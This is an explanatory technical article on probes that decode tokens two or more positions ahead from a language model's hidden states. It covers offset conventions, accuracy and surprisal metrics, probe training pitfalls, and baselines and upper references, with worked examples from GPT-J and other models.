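# Accuracy of future-token probes across layer depth, offset distance and model size

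## What a future-token probe is and how its accuracy is scored

A future-token probe is a small decoder trained to predict, from a single internal vector of a language model, a token two or more positions ahead in the text. Most language models produce text one token at a time, so at the position where the researcher takes the vector, the model has to produce only the next token. The probe tests whether the vector also contains information about later tokens. Its accuracy is the share of test cases in which it predicts the right token, and this varies with the layer the vector comes from, the distance to the token and the size of the model.

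*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", which is correctly continued by "New", "York", "City". At "in", the model needs to predict only "New". The question is whether its internal vector at "in" already contains information about "York".

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. GPT-J-6B, the six-billion-parameter model that Pal and colleagues studied, has a vocabulary of 50,400 tokens. The software splits a text into tokens, replaces each with its number in the list, and looks up a vector for that number in a table called the embedding matrix. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates these steps with a very small model, Pythia-70m, in which "The"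 is token 510, so its vector is entry 510 of the table.

The model is a transformer, a network that passes these vectors through a stack of layers (28 in GPT-J-6B). Each layer adds something to the vector at every position, partly through attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and partly through a small network that works on each position alone. The vector for one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. In GPT-J-6B, it is a list of 4,096 numbers.

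At the bottom of the stack, the hidden state at "in" encodes little more than the word "in". In higher layers, attention can add that the sentence is about Madison Square Garden and that a place name comes next. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by a second table, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. "New" has the highest probability, so the program appends it to the text. The model then computes another stack of hidden states at "New" and uses it to predict "York". (Text produced by always taking the most probable token is the model's greedy output.) Because the model predicts "York" in a separate step, with "New" as input, it could still predict "York" if the hidden states at "in" held no information about it.

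Training does not directly require such a trace either. At every position, the training procedure compares the model's probabilities with the token that follows and adjusts the model's weights to make that token more probable. Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues point out in *LightMTP* (2026) that the explicit signal concerns only the next token. However, later positions draw on earlier ones through attention, so an error in predicting "York" also indirectly produces a correction to the computation at "in". Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) start from this indirect effect in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. Researchers therefore have to measure how much information about later tokens ends up in a hidden state.

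### A probe on a frozen model

To build a probe, a researcher runs a finished model over many texts and leaves its weights as they are. This is what "frozen" means. At each position the researcher stores the hidden state after some chosen layer, together with the token that stands, say, two places further on. The probe learns to map the one to the other. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, use about the simplest version there is:

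f(h) = softmax(Wh + b)

Here h is the hidden state, W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and b is a list of constants. Training changes only W and b. The trained probe's only input is the hidden state at "in", so "New" and the earlier words of the prompt can affect its prediction only through that vector.

Future-token probes grew out of tools for decoding the next token from a model's intermediate layers. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) introduced the logit lens, which multiplies a hidden state from a middle layer by the model's own unembedding matrix, skipping the remaining layers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) introduced the tuned lens, which first applies a learned linear correction for each layer, because different layers can represent the same thing differently.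 In the phrase "in New York City", both lenses show at which layer "New" can be decoded from the hidden state at "in". A future-token probe uses the same state to predict a later token, such as "York" or "City".

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduced a newer, related method, the Jacobian lens, in 2026. It scores each token by the average effect of a hidden state on the model's output at the current position and all later ones. The lens might well give "York" a high score at "in", but because it pools the positions, it doesn't measure accuracy for the token exactly two places ahead.

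A correct answer from a future-token probe doesn't prove that the hidden state contains the future token. Suppose the probe returns "York" when the model is about to output "New". The hidden state may contain "York", but it very probably contains "New", and a probe with trainable weights can learn from its own training texts that "York" tends to follow "New". In that case, the probe has supplied "York" itself. Wu and colleagues note more generally that a classifier that learns to do the task on its own makes the hidden states seem to contain more information than they do, and that its score may mean little without a reasonable baseline. For future tokens, an obvious baseline is a prediction from the frequency of word pairs.

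### Counting the offset

The offset d is the number of positions from the hidden state to the target token. In "in New York City", for the hidden state at "in", "New" is at d = 1, "York" at d = 2 and "City" at d = 3. Future-token probes predict tokens at d = 2 or more.

Papers have no shared convention for numbering offsets. Pal and colleagues label the next token N = 0 because they index each prediction by the position at which the model makes it. N = 1 refers to the distribution the model produces at "New", one position after "in", and this distribution predicts "York". So d = N + 1, and their range from N = 0 to N = 3 covers offsets 1 to 4. Wu and colleagues' τ works the same way, because it counts the model's later computations, each of which predicts the token after its own position.

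In Ma and Rui's work, k instead equals d, because their probe takes a hidden state at position i and predicts the token at position i + k. Czinczoll and colleagues use k the same way when they probe. Suleymanzade, McLeish and colleagues (2026) call this distance j in *Looped Models are Fast Multi-Token Predictors*. In *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* (2025), the "2nd token" is also the token at d = 2.

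| Source | Symbol | "New" (d = 1) | "York" (d = 2) | "City" (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | N | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Wu and colleagues | τ | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Ma and Rui | k | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Czinczoll and colleagues | k | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Suleymanzade and colleagues | j | 1 | 2 | 3 |

N = 2 in one paper and k = 2 in another are not directly comparable, because the first refers to "City" and the second to "York". In their experiments on rhyming couplets, Ma and Rui use i for the position of the hidden state, counted from the line break. The distance from that position to the rhyme word varies between couplets, so i cannot be converted into d.

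### Top-1 accuracy, top-5 accuracy and surprisal

Suppose that a probe for d = 2, applied to the state at "in", gives its highest probabilities to these five tokens (the numbers are invented):

| Rank | Token | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | City | 0.24 |
| 2 | the | 0.18 |
| 3 | York | 0.15 |
| 4 | , | 0.08 |
| 5 | Jersey | 0.05 |

The target is "York". This prediction fails on top-1 accuracy, which gives credit only when the target ranks first, but passes on top-5 accuracy, which gives credit when the target ranks anywhere in the first five. Over a test set, each accuracy is the share of predictions that pass, and top-5 accuracy can never be lower than top-1 accuracy for the same probe. The argument for the looser score, which nostalgebraist already made for the logit lens, is that a token that has risen into the top few of some 50,000 candidates is a sign of real information, even if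 the order at the very top is still wrong.

Surprisal depends on the probability that a probe assigns to the target token, not only on the token's rank. *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) defines it in the usual way, as the negative logarithm of a token's probability given the preceding context. With base 2 the unit is the bit, so "York" at 0.15 has a surprisal of 2.7 bits. If the probe had given it only 0.10, "York" would still rank third and both accuracies would be unchanged, but the surprisal would rise to 3.3 bits. Lower scores are better, and a probe that spread its probability evenly over GPT-J-6B's vocabulary would score 15.6 bits.

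Pal and colleagues use scores with similar names that work the other way round. The scores come from *Jump to Conclusions* (Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues, 2023), where they measure how well a shortcut through the network reproduces the model's own output. Precision@k checks whether the probe's top token is among the *model's* k most probable tokens. Suppose the model, given the prompt plus "New", ranks "York", "Jersey", "Orleans", "Haven" and "England" highest. The probe in the table ranks "City" first, which is not among those five, so it fails precision@5 although it passes top-5 accuracy. A probe that ranked "Jersey" first would pass precision@5 even if "York" were nowhere on its list.

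Precision@1 equals top-1 accuracy when the target is the model's own most probable token. For larger k, precision@k and top-k accuracy measure different things, so the precision@5 of Pal and colleagues is not directly comparable with the top-5 accuracy of Ma and Rui. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) uses the Future Lens probe but checks whether the true token at d = 2 is among the probe's own top k, so its score does not match the precision@5 of Pal and colleagues either.

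The same reversal applies to surprisal, which Yom Din and colleagues compute from the probability that the model gives to the probe's top token. If the probe's top token after "New" is "City" and the model gives it a probability of 0.002, the surprisal is 9 bits, however strongly the probe preferred "City".

All of these scores are estimates from a finite sample, and Ma and Rui give 95% intervals for theirs. The interval is about ±0.5 percentage points on ordinary text, with about 21,000 test tokens, and about ±7 points on 200 test couplets when accuracy is near 50%. The interval for ordinary text is probably too narrow, because the 21,000 tokens come from 200 passages and neighbouring tokens in a passage are not independent.

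### What changes with layer, offset and model size

A study can hold two of these quantities fixed and vary the third. Each comparison goes wrong in its own way.

Belrose and colleagues describe a "representational drift" in which the directions a model uses to encode information shift from layer to layer. A probe trained on layer 10 may therefore fail on layer 20 even if all the information is still there, so a fair comparison needs a separate probe for every layer, trained on the same data with the same care. It also needs a baseline. *How Much is Left?* (2026), which probes for the number of tokens a model has left to write, includes the embedding output, layer 0, as its baseline. In the running example, a probe at layer 0 could learn only which tokens tend to come two places after the word "in". Any accuracy beyond that at a higher layer must draw on the rest of the prompt.

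The target token changes with the offset d, so the probe has to be fitted separately for each offset if the question is what the hidden state contains. A decoder trained to predict "York" has not been trained to predict "City". Each offset also needs its own baseline, because a probe can score above zero at any distance by guessing frequent tokens such as "the" and the comma. An accuracy that levels off at large offsets might reflect information about distant tokens in the hidden state, or it might only reflect how common those frequent tokens are.

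Model size is the hardest of the three to isolate, because so much else changes with it. Ma and Rui's largest models show the problem:

| Model | Layers | Width of hidden state | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 62 | 5,376 | 262,208 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 5,120 | 151,936 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 8,192 | 128,256 |

The matrix W in a linear probe has as many entries as the model's width times its vocabulary size, which is about 1.4 billion for Gemma-3-27B, 1.05 billion for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.78 billion for Qwen3-32B. The smallest of the three models therefore gets the largest probe, and a difference in accuracy could come from the probe as easily as from the model. Comparing models at the same layer number can also mean comparing them at different relative depths, since layer 40 is halfway through Llama-3.1-70B but nearly two thirds of the way through Gemma-3-27B. The same offset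 can also reach different text in different models. Qwen3 and Llama-3 treat a comma followed by a line break as one token and Gemma-3 treats it as two, so d = 2 across such a break reaches a different piece of text in Gemma-3 than in the other two.

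## Choosing the prediction target and training the probe

Before comparing layers, offsets or models, a researcher has to decide which token counts as correct. For the hidden state at a given token, the target two places ahead can be the token a human author wrote or the one the model itself would produce. The same probe can score quite differently on these two targets.

### Real text or the model's own output

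Czinczoll and colleagues take their targets from real text, specifically educational web pages that they kept out of their models' training data. This takes little compute, because one pass over a document yields a hidden state and a target for nearly every position. However, if a page reads "Madison Square Garden is located in the heart of Manhattan", the target at d = 2 from "in" is "heart", and the probe is marked wrong for predicting "York" even if the hidden state encodes that token. The probe's accuracy therefore depends partly on how predictable the text is.

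Ma and Rui instead give the model a passage, have it continue greedily, and train the probe on the tokens it generates. These tokens don't depend on a human writer's free choices, which raises the highest accuracy a probe could reach. But greedy continuations often fall into repetition, and once a model is repeating a sentence, the token several places ahead is easy to predict. Ma and Rui fit their unigram baseline to the continuations themselves, so it accounts for which tokens are frequent there but not for repeated phrases.

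A probe can also learn from the model's whole probability distribution over the later token, as Pal and colleagues' probe does. If GPT-J assigns 85% to "York" and 6% to "Jersey" after "New" (invented numbers), that one example also teaches the probe that "Jersey" was possible. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* trains its probe the same way, on the model's distribution after the article "a" or "an". This target depends on the token in between, so GPT-J's distribution after "New" describes its own continuation only if it would also have generated "New".

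### Which positions to include

Pal and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping only positions where GPT-J's most probable next token is the one in the text, so at d = 2 the token in between is also the model's top prediction. Greedy output needs no such filter, since every token in it is already the model's most probable next token.

Keeping only positions where the model gets the next token right selects for easy positions. A model most often gets the next token right inside long words, set phrases and boilerplate, where the token after that also tends to be easy to predict. Suppose a probe for d = 2 is right at 40% of the positions that pass the filter and 10% of the others, and that half of all positions pass. For the same model and probe, a study would report 40% accuracy with the filter and 25% without it.

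Pal and colleagues give only filtered results, so the size of the filter's effect is unknown, but one of their breakdowns suggests that it is large. With their most accurate method, accuracy at d = 2 was 26% where GPT-J's confidence in its prediction was below 30%, 57% and 77% in the next two confidence groups, and 95% where confidence was above 90%. Keeping only correct predictions mostly removes low-confidence positions, so the filter very probably raised all their accuracies, including that of their bigram baseline, which they ran on the same test positions. Comparisons within the study are therefore fairer than comparisons with studies that kept every position.

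The choice of text also matters. Pal and colleagues took their token positions from the Pile, a text collection that was also GPT-J's training data. In the Cognitive Revolution interview *Opening AI's Black Box*, Koyena Pal recalled that the project grew out of work on memorised text, such as licences that a model reproduces word for word. A model that has memorised a passage can predict it many tokens ahead, so accuracy on training text may overstate accuracy on new text.

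### The vocabulary probe, the hidden-state probe and the perceptron

Write h for the hidden state at position t after the chosen layer, and x for the target token at position t + d. The vocabulary probe, the linear probe from the previous section, assigns each token a probability directly:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

loss = −log p(x)

The probe's loss is the cross-entropy, which for a single target token is that token's surprisal under the probe's predicted distribution p. Training lowers the average loss in small steps. When the target is a distribution q, the loss is −Σ q(v) log p(v), summed over all tokens v.

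The hidden-state probe takes a detour through the model's own output layer. It predicts the final-layer state at the position just before the target, and the unembedding matrix U turns this into token scores:

ĥ = Ah + c, trained to approximate the final-layer state at position t + d − 1

p = softmax(Uĥ)

To predict "York", the probe maps the state at "in" to the final state at "New". U already maps final states to tokens, so the probe doesn't have to learn that mapping.

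There are two ways to train A and c. One is to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and true states, but this can work poorly when the future is uncertain. If "York" and "Jersey" are equally likely, the best prediction by this measure is the average of two different final states, which may decode to a token that fits neither. The other is to compare the decoded probabilities with the model's, as the allomorph study does. That study also restricts the matrix to be orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect a vector but not stretch it. This makes the map easy to invert and roughly halves the number of free parameters.

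A small nonlinear probe, usually a two-layer perceptron, puts a layer of its own between the hidden state and the output:

p = softmax(W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂)

The function σ is nonlinear (a common choice sets negative numbers to zero), so the probe can respond to combinations of evidence. A perceptron can be trained to raise the score for "York" only when the state indicates both "New" and a place in the United States, while a linear probe can only add up the separate pieces of evidence.

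*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained such perceptrons, one per offset, on a 0.3-billion-parameter model of an artificial grammar with 32 tokens. Their input was the whole block of hidden states over all layers and earlier positions, so they measured more than the information in a single state. The paper argues that the perceptron's results are an upper bound on what a linear probe could extract, because a linear probe is a special case of the perceptron. This holds for the best possible perceptron with a wide enough middle layer, but one trained on limited data can overfit and do worse than a linear probe. The paper found the probe results inconclusive about long-range planning.

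Each layer and offset can have its own probe, or they can share one. Separate probes are safer because the representation changes from layer to layer, but they require many more weights. For Gemma-3-27B, one vocabulary probe for each of the 62 layers comes to about 87 billion weights for a single offset, more than three times as many as the model has. Pal and colleagues trained a separate decoder for each layer to measure accuracy, but Pal told Cognitive Revolution that their visualisation tool applies the best layer's decoder to every hidden state. The tool's readings at other layers may therefore be worse than those layers' own decoders would give.

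### How the two main studies trained their probes

| | Pal and colleagues | Ma and Rui, general text |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-J-6B (28 layers) | Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B, Llama-3.1-70B |
| Source of text | The Pile | The Pile |
| Training data | 100,000 positions | 1,000 sequences |
| Test data | 1,000 positions | 200 sequences, about 21,000 tokens |
| Filter | Next token predicted correctly | None reported |
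| Target | GPT-J's own prediction | Greedy continuation |
| Linear probes | Vocabulary and hidden-state | Vocabulary |
| Offsets | d = 1 to 4 | Several, including d = 8 |

Training positions in the study by Pal and colleagues have an average of 518 tokens of context, and test positions have an average of 535. With 1,000 test positions, the 95% interval around an accuracy of 30% is about ±3 percentage points. The study uses four probes of each linear type at each layer, one per offset, for a total of 112 of each type.

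Pal and colleagues also built two decoders that use GPT-J itself. The first runs the model on a generic prompt such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about" and replaces the hidden state at the prompt's last token with the state from "in". The second, the learned prompt, replaces the generic words with ten trainable vectors. They trained one such prompt for each layer, on 10,000 of the 100,000 positions, so that the model's output after the transplant would match its output in the original context. The learned prompt produced the confidence figures above and had the highest accuracy in the study. Unlike the linear probes, however, it predicts "York" from both the transplanted state and the token "New", so part of its success may come from "New" alone.

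Ma and Rui tested how much a linear probe can recover from ordinary text, as a control for their work on rhyme. They split the data by sequence, which keeps neighbouring positions of one passage from landing in both the training and the test set. They trained each probe with AdamW for ten epochs, using a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, a weight decay of 10⁻³ and a batch size of 32.

They don't give the number of training tokens, but it can be estimated from the test set, where 200 sequences yielded about 21,000 tokens. At that rate, 1,000 training sequences should yield roughly 105,000. If a batch holds 32 positions, ten passes take about 33,000 steps. In the usual implementation of AdamW, each step shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. That fraction is one ten-millionth here, so the total shrinkage over the whole run is about 0.3%. The weight decay therefore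 did almost nothing to prevent overfitting.

The number of training steps also indicates little about the amount of data used. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trained linear probes for 20,000 steps, fewer than Ma and Rui, on models trained on simple children's stories. But it drew on those models' full training set and used the same batch size as in their pretraining, while Ma and Rui made ten passes over the same set of about 105,000 positions.

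### More weights than examples

The table below counts the weights in each decoder, leaving out the constants b and c, which are small by comparison.

| Decoder | Weights | Training positions | Weights per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary probe, GPT-J | 4,096 × 50,400 ≈ 206 million | 100,000 | about 2,060 |
| Hidden-state probe, GPT-J | 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 17 million | 100,000 | about 170 |
| Learned prompt, GPT-J | 10 × 4,096 ≈ 41,000 | 10,000 | about 4 |
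| Vocabulary probe, Gemma-3-27B | 5,376 × 262,208 ≈ 1.4 billion | about 105,000 | about 13,400 |

The ratio overstates the problem for the hidden-state probe. Each training position supplies 4,096 target numbers, one for each entry of the future state. Each row of A therefore has 100,000 examples for fitting its 4,096 weights, which is plenty.

A vocabulary probe with single tokens as targets learns far less from the same data, because each position provides a positive example for only one row of W. With 100,000 positions, there are on average two examples per token for GPT-J's vocabulary of 50,400 tokens and 0.4 for Gemma-3-27B's, where at least 60% of tokens never occur as a target. Training only pushes down the score of a token that never occurs, so the probe will almost never rank it in the top five, whatever the hidden state contains. Tokens that occur only a few times are prone to overfitting.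 If "York" is the target three times, the thousands of weights in its row can pick out those three states by accidental features that won't recur in the test set.

The averages exaggerate the effect on accuracy, because common tokens make up much of any text and have many examples each. Training on full distributions, as Pal and colleagues do, also helps, because every row gets some training signal from every position. Still, Czinczoll and colleagues had far more training data per token. They used up to two million positions per offset, with a fifth held out for testing, and a vocabulary of only 32,768 tokens, which leaves an average of up to 49 training examples per token. They also tested every model on the same positions, so that no model got an easier sample.

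The GPT-J results show that a vocabulary probe can miss much of the information in the hidden state. Combining the hidden-state probe's two formulas gives softmax(UAh + Uc). Apart from a normalisation step in the model's output layer, this is a vocabulary probe whose matrix W equals UA, so a perfectly trained vocabulary probe should do at least about as well as a hidden-state probe. At d = 1, however, the best layer gave 98.0% for the hidden-state probe and only 85.7% for the vocabulary probe. The last-layer state does contain the needed information, since the model's own output layer predicts the next token from it. The 12-point gap must therefore come almost entirely from training.

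At d = 2, the two probes scored within two points of each other. Pal told Cognitive Revolution that this surprised her, because the vocabulary probe has to learn its own decoder and she had expected it to need much more data. Both probes are linear and learned from the same 100,000 positions, so they can miss the same information. Their similar scores therefore don't establish that they extracted nearly everything there was, which was the interviewer's first reading. Pal agreed that the researchers had tried to exhaust what a linear method can do, but even if they had succeeded, the state could still hold information that no linear probe can read.

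A bigger probe can create new problems. When the interviewer suggested training a whole transformer as the decoder, Bau replied that it would probably need millions or hundreds of millions of examples, and that it might then just memorise which tokens follow which vectors. A perceptron with a narrow middle layer would be smaller than the linear vocabulary probe. On GPT-J, with 512 units in the middle, it would have about 28 million weights, a seventh as many as the linear probe. It would be nonlinear and still easier to train on little data, but it would have to represent everything about the future token in 512 numbers.

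### For which offset did Pal and colleagues train their probes?

Pal and colleagues write in their set-up that they trained four linear probes at each layer, one for each N from 0 to 3 (d = 1 to 4). But in their appendix, they write that the main results come from models trained for N = 1 and then tested at the other values of N.

For the linear probes, the appendix statement can't be right at N = 0, and those results must come from probes trained for N = 0. A linear probe's only input is the hidden state at "in", so its top token doesn't depend on the offset used for scoring. A probe trained for N = 1 should return "York". To reach 98.0% at N = 0, it would have to return "New" almost every time, which would be the wrong token for the offset it was trained on.

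The statement does make sense for the learned prompt, because the researcher can append "New" or "New York" after the transplanted state and so use a single prompt for every offset. At N = 0 the prompt hardly matters, because a state transplanted at the last layer goes straight to the output layer. The handwritten prompts, which involve no training, score 97.0% at this offset, the same as the learned ones.

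It is unclear which linear probes the main results use at N = 2 and N = 3. Probes for every offset very probably existed, because the appendix has a separate figure for each of the four training offsets and each caption refers to all the methods. Bau's remark to Cognitive Revolution that Pal trained models for "every layer and every token" also suggests this. But the captions are imprecise, since "all the methods" would include the handwritten prompts and the bigram counts, which have no training offset. If the main results use the probes trained for N = 1 at N = 2 and N = 3, part of the fall in accuracy with distance comes from using probes trained for a different offset.

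### Signs of a badly trained probe

| Choice | What can go wrong | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Real text as target | Unpredictable authors lower the score | The model's own next-token accuracy is low on the same text |
| Greedy output as target | Repetition raises the score | Accuracy drops without the continuations that repeat themselves |
| Only positions with a correct next token | Easy positions raise the score | Accuracy drops when the same probe runs on all positions |
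| Vocabulary probe on little data | Overfitting | Accuracy is far higher on the training data than on the test data |
| Large vocabulary | Too few examples of rare tokens | Accuracy is near zero for targets that are rare in the training data |
| Perceptron instead of linear probe | More capacity than the data supports | A linear probe scores higher on the same test set |
| One probe for several layers | Poor fit at some layers | Separate probes score higher there |
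| Random split by position | Neighbouring positions in both sets | Accuracy drops with a split by document |

Two further checks take little compute. The first is to train the same probe for d = 1 at the last layer with greedy output as the target, where a good probe should come close to 100% accuracy. Pal described the results at N = 0 as a sanity check of this kind, and the vocabulary probe's 85.7% is a warning sign by that standard. The second is to train the probe on a quarter, half and all of the data. If accuracy is still rising when all the data is used, the probe needs more examples, and its score is only a lower bound on what the state contains.

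Results for small groups in the test set need the same caution. Pal and colleagues break down the accuracy at layer 14 by the type of the last context token. For numbers, the vocabulary probe scores 12.5% and the hidden-state probe 16.7%. But only 24 of the 1,000 test positions end in a number, so the hidden-state probe got just one more answer right, four instead of three.

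## Baselines and upper references for reading an accuracy

One of the linear probes that Pal and colleagues trained on GPT-J was right in 29.2% of test cases at d = 2. This number is hard to interpret on its own, because a method that ignores the hidden state would also get some tokens right, and on many texts no method could get all of them right. A researcher therefore needs a lower baseline, which shows how well a method can do without the hidden state, and an upper reference, which estimates the best possible score on the same positions.

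### Five lower baselines

| Baseline | What it has to go on | What a clearly higher probe score rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram model | How common each token is | The probe only predicts frequent tokens |
| Probe on the embedding layer | The current token, "in" | The probe relies only on the current token |
| Bigram model | One token and the frequency of token pairs | The probe only completes common pairs |
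| Probe on an untrained network | A random mixture of the current and earlier tokens | The model's training contributed nothing |
| Control task with random labels | Labels that the probe can only memorise | The probe only memorised a table |

Every linear probe can represent a unigram model. If all the entries of W are zero, the probe outputs softmax(b), the same prediction at every position, and the loss is lowest when b holds the logarithms of the token frequencies. A well-trained probe should therefore at least match the unigram model on new text. One that scores clearly lower has overfitted or needs more training.

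Ma and Rui compare their probes on ordinary text with a unigram model, and at d = 8 the two are indistinguishable at every layer. They conclude that hidden states don't generally contain information about specific tokens that far ahead. However, a probe with very few training examples per token may learn only token frequencies, so matching the unigram model doesn't prove that the information is missing.

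The embedding-layer probe can learn only which tokens tend to appear two places after "in". A researcher can check the probe's training by counting these tokens directly. If the probe is much less accurate than predictions from the counts, it needs more data.

For the untrained-network baseline, the researcher trains a probe on the hidden states of the same architecture with random weights. Random attention still mixes some of the vectors for "Madison" and "Garden" into the state at "in". The probe may detect those words and learn from its own training texts that "York" often follows them. Only accuracy above what this probe reaches depends on what the real model learned. Pal and colleagues report only a bigram baseline, so we don't know how well their probes would have done on a random network.

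Ma and Rui cite Hewitt and Liang (2019), who introduced control tasks, for the warning that a flexible probe can reach high accuracy by memorising labels. In a control task, each word has a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can predict the labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

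The idea needs adapting for future tokens, where the probe might decode "New" and supply "York" itself. A suitable control would give each possible next token a random partner, say "lamp" for "New" and "seven" for "Los", and train the probe to predict the partner from the hidden state one position before that token. The model was never trained on these pairings, so its hidden state should not encode "lamp". If the probe still predicts "lamp" at new positions, it must have decoded "New" and applied a pairing it memorised during training. It could have learned to predict "York" in the same way. Shuffling the targets among positions would not be an adequate substitute, because nothing a probe memorised would carry over to the test set, and every probe would score near the unigram level there.

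A researcher can also test the probe on cases where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* does this for the choice between "a" and "an". It trains a linear classifier on token embeddings to tell whether a word starts with a vowel or consonant sound, using only words whose first letter matches the sound, such as "apple" and "banana". The test words are exceptions such as "hour" and "university", for which the first letter always gives the wrong answer. The classifier gets 41 of 41 exceptions right for Llama-3.2-3B, 39 of 41 for Qwen2.5-3B and 49 of 50 for Gemma-3-1B, so it can't be relying on spelling alone. The equivalent test for a future-token probe would measure its accuracy at the positions where a bigram model fails.

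### Which token does the bigram baseline start from?

Pal and colleagues built their bigram model from 900,000 documents of the Pile and report that it reaches 20.1% accuracy at d = 2. They don't say which token the model predicts from. In the phrase "in New York", if the probe receives the hidden state at "in" and predicts "York", the bigram model could use either "in" or "New".

The bigram model very probably starts from "New", although neither the paper nor the Cognitive Revolution interview settles it. In the interview, the host described the baseline as looking at the current word and predicting the next one, and elsewhere he used "current token" for the token that the model is about to produce, which is "New" in this example. Pal then explained that there is no baseline for N = 2 and N = 3 (d = 3 and 4) because these would have needed trigram and four-gram models, which were too large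 to compute. That fits a baseline that uses the tokens in between, with "New" predicting "York" and "New York" predicting "City". A baseline that started from "in" and skipped the tokens in between would need only pair counts at every offset.

The meaning of the 20.1% depends on which token the baseline starts from. If it started from "in", a probe could beat it by decoding "New" from the hidden state and completing the pair. If it starts from "New", it already has the next token, which the probe must first decode. A probe that could read only "New" from the state, and had learned the pair frequencies well, would then score about 20%. The linear probe's 9-point lead over the baseline would be evidence that the state contains more than "New". This could be "York" itself or the topic of the text, which makes some continuations of "New" more likely.

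The learned prompt's best accuracy at d = 2 is above 48%. A baseline that starts from "New" is the natural comparison because the prompt also receives "New" as an input.

The two scores also don't determine how often the probe is right where the bigram model is wrong. Out of 1,000 test positions, the bigram model is right at 201 and the probe at 292. If the probe is right everywhere the bigram model is, it gets only 91 of the other 799 positions, or 11%. If the two are never right at the same position, it gets 292 of the 799, or 37%. To narrow this range, Pal and colleagues would have to publish how often both are right. Even then, the baseline at these 799 positions would be slightly above zero, because a probe that relied only on somewhat different pair statistics would occasionally be right where the bigram model is wrong.

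The 20.1% baseline is for d = 2, so it is the wrong comparison for the linear probes at d = 3 and d = 4, where the interview's host was surprised to see them fall below it. No one has computed the right baselines for those longer offsets. Computing them would take less work than Pal suggested. A complete trigram table for GPT-J's vocabulary has about 128 trillion possible entries, but a test set of 1,000 positions contains at most 1,000 two-token contexts, and a researcher needs to count only what follows those contexts.

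### The marginalised prediction

An upper reference for d = 2 can come from the model itself. The model gives probabilities for the next token, and for the token after that once the next one is known. Summing over all possible next tokens y gives its probability for a token x two places ahead:

p(x at t+2 | context) = Σ p(x | context, y) · p(y | context)

To compute the marginalised prediction for "York" two places after "in", the researcher first runs the model on the prompt alone. The researcher then appends "New", runs the model again, and multiplies the probability it gives to "York" by the probability it gave to "New" in the first run. The researcher repeats this for "the", "Manhattan" and every other possible next token, then adds the products to get the probability of "York".

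The full sum for GPT-J would take 50,400 extra runs per position. *On multi-token prediction for efficient LLM inference* therefore keeps only the most probable next tokens, up to a total probability of 0.99, and rescales the result to sum to 1. The omitted tokens have a combined probability of at most 0.01, so omitting them can change the top-ranked prediction only if the top two predictions are within one percentage point of each other. The number of runs still grows quickly with the offset, and the paper stops at d = 2. If 50 next tokens are kept, d = 2 takes 50 extra runs and d = 3 takes about 2,500 more.

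The paper also reports results for extra output layers, called heads, trained to predict the token at d = 2 directly. The heads were attached to four Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and trained on German-to-English translation. With the rest of the model frozen, they reached a top-5 accuracy of 50% to 61%, while the marginalised prediction reached 68% to 78%, rising with model size. The heads fell 14 to 19 points short even though each is a whole transformer layer that can attend to all earlier positions, unlike a probe on a single hidden state.

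Part of that gap comes from a difference in training rather than from information missing in the hidden states. The researchers had lightly fine-tuned the models behind the marginalised figures on the same translation task, but not the frozen models. When they fine-tuned the models together with their heads, the best results rose to between 59% and 67%, still below the marginalised prediction for every model.

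The marginalised prediction is a reference, not a strict ceiling. It normally has a large advantage over a probe because it uses every layer and every earlier position and runs the model many times. But it also inherits the model's mistakes. If a model predicts British spelling and the test texts are American, a probe trained on similar American texts could score higher than the marginalised prediction.

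### How the target limits the score

Probe accuracy has different upper limits on greedy output and real text, and an example with four tokens shows why. Suppose the next token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. A is followed by C (0.55) or D (0.45), and B is followed by C (0.1) or D (0.9).

| Next two tokens | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, C | 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33 |
| A, D | 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 |
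| B, C | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| B, D | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 |

Adding the two rows that end in D gives 0.63, and the two that end in C give 0.37. The marginalised prediction for d = 2 is therefore D. The greedy output, however, is A followed by C, because the model first commits to A and then takes the most probable token after it. (The most probable pair is B, D, which greedy decoding never produces.)

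| Target at d = 2 | Right answer in this context | Highest possible top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy output | Always C | 100% |
| Text sampled from the model | D in 63% of cases, C in 37% | 63%, by always answering D |
| Real text | Depends on what people write here | 63% if the model's probabilities are correct |

The context completely determines the greedy output, so a perfect decoder could in principle reach 100% accuracy. However, the model produces C only after a second run with A as input and access to all the earlier positions, and a single hidden state may not contain enough information to replace that run. The 100% limit also applies to Pal and colleagues' setup at d = 2, because their filter would keep only the texts that continue with A, so the target would always be C.

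On real text, the limit varies with context, and the limit for a whole test set is the average. Suppose half of the positions lie inside set phrases, where the best possible guess is right 95% of the time, and the other half are open, where it is right 25% of the time. The limit is then 60%. A probe that scores 45% on this text reaches three quarters of the limit, while the same score on greedy output is less than half of the limit.

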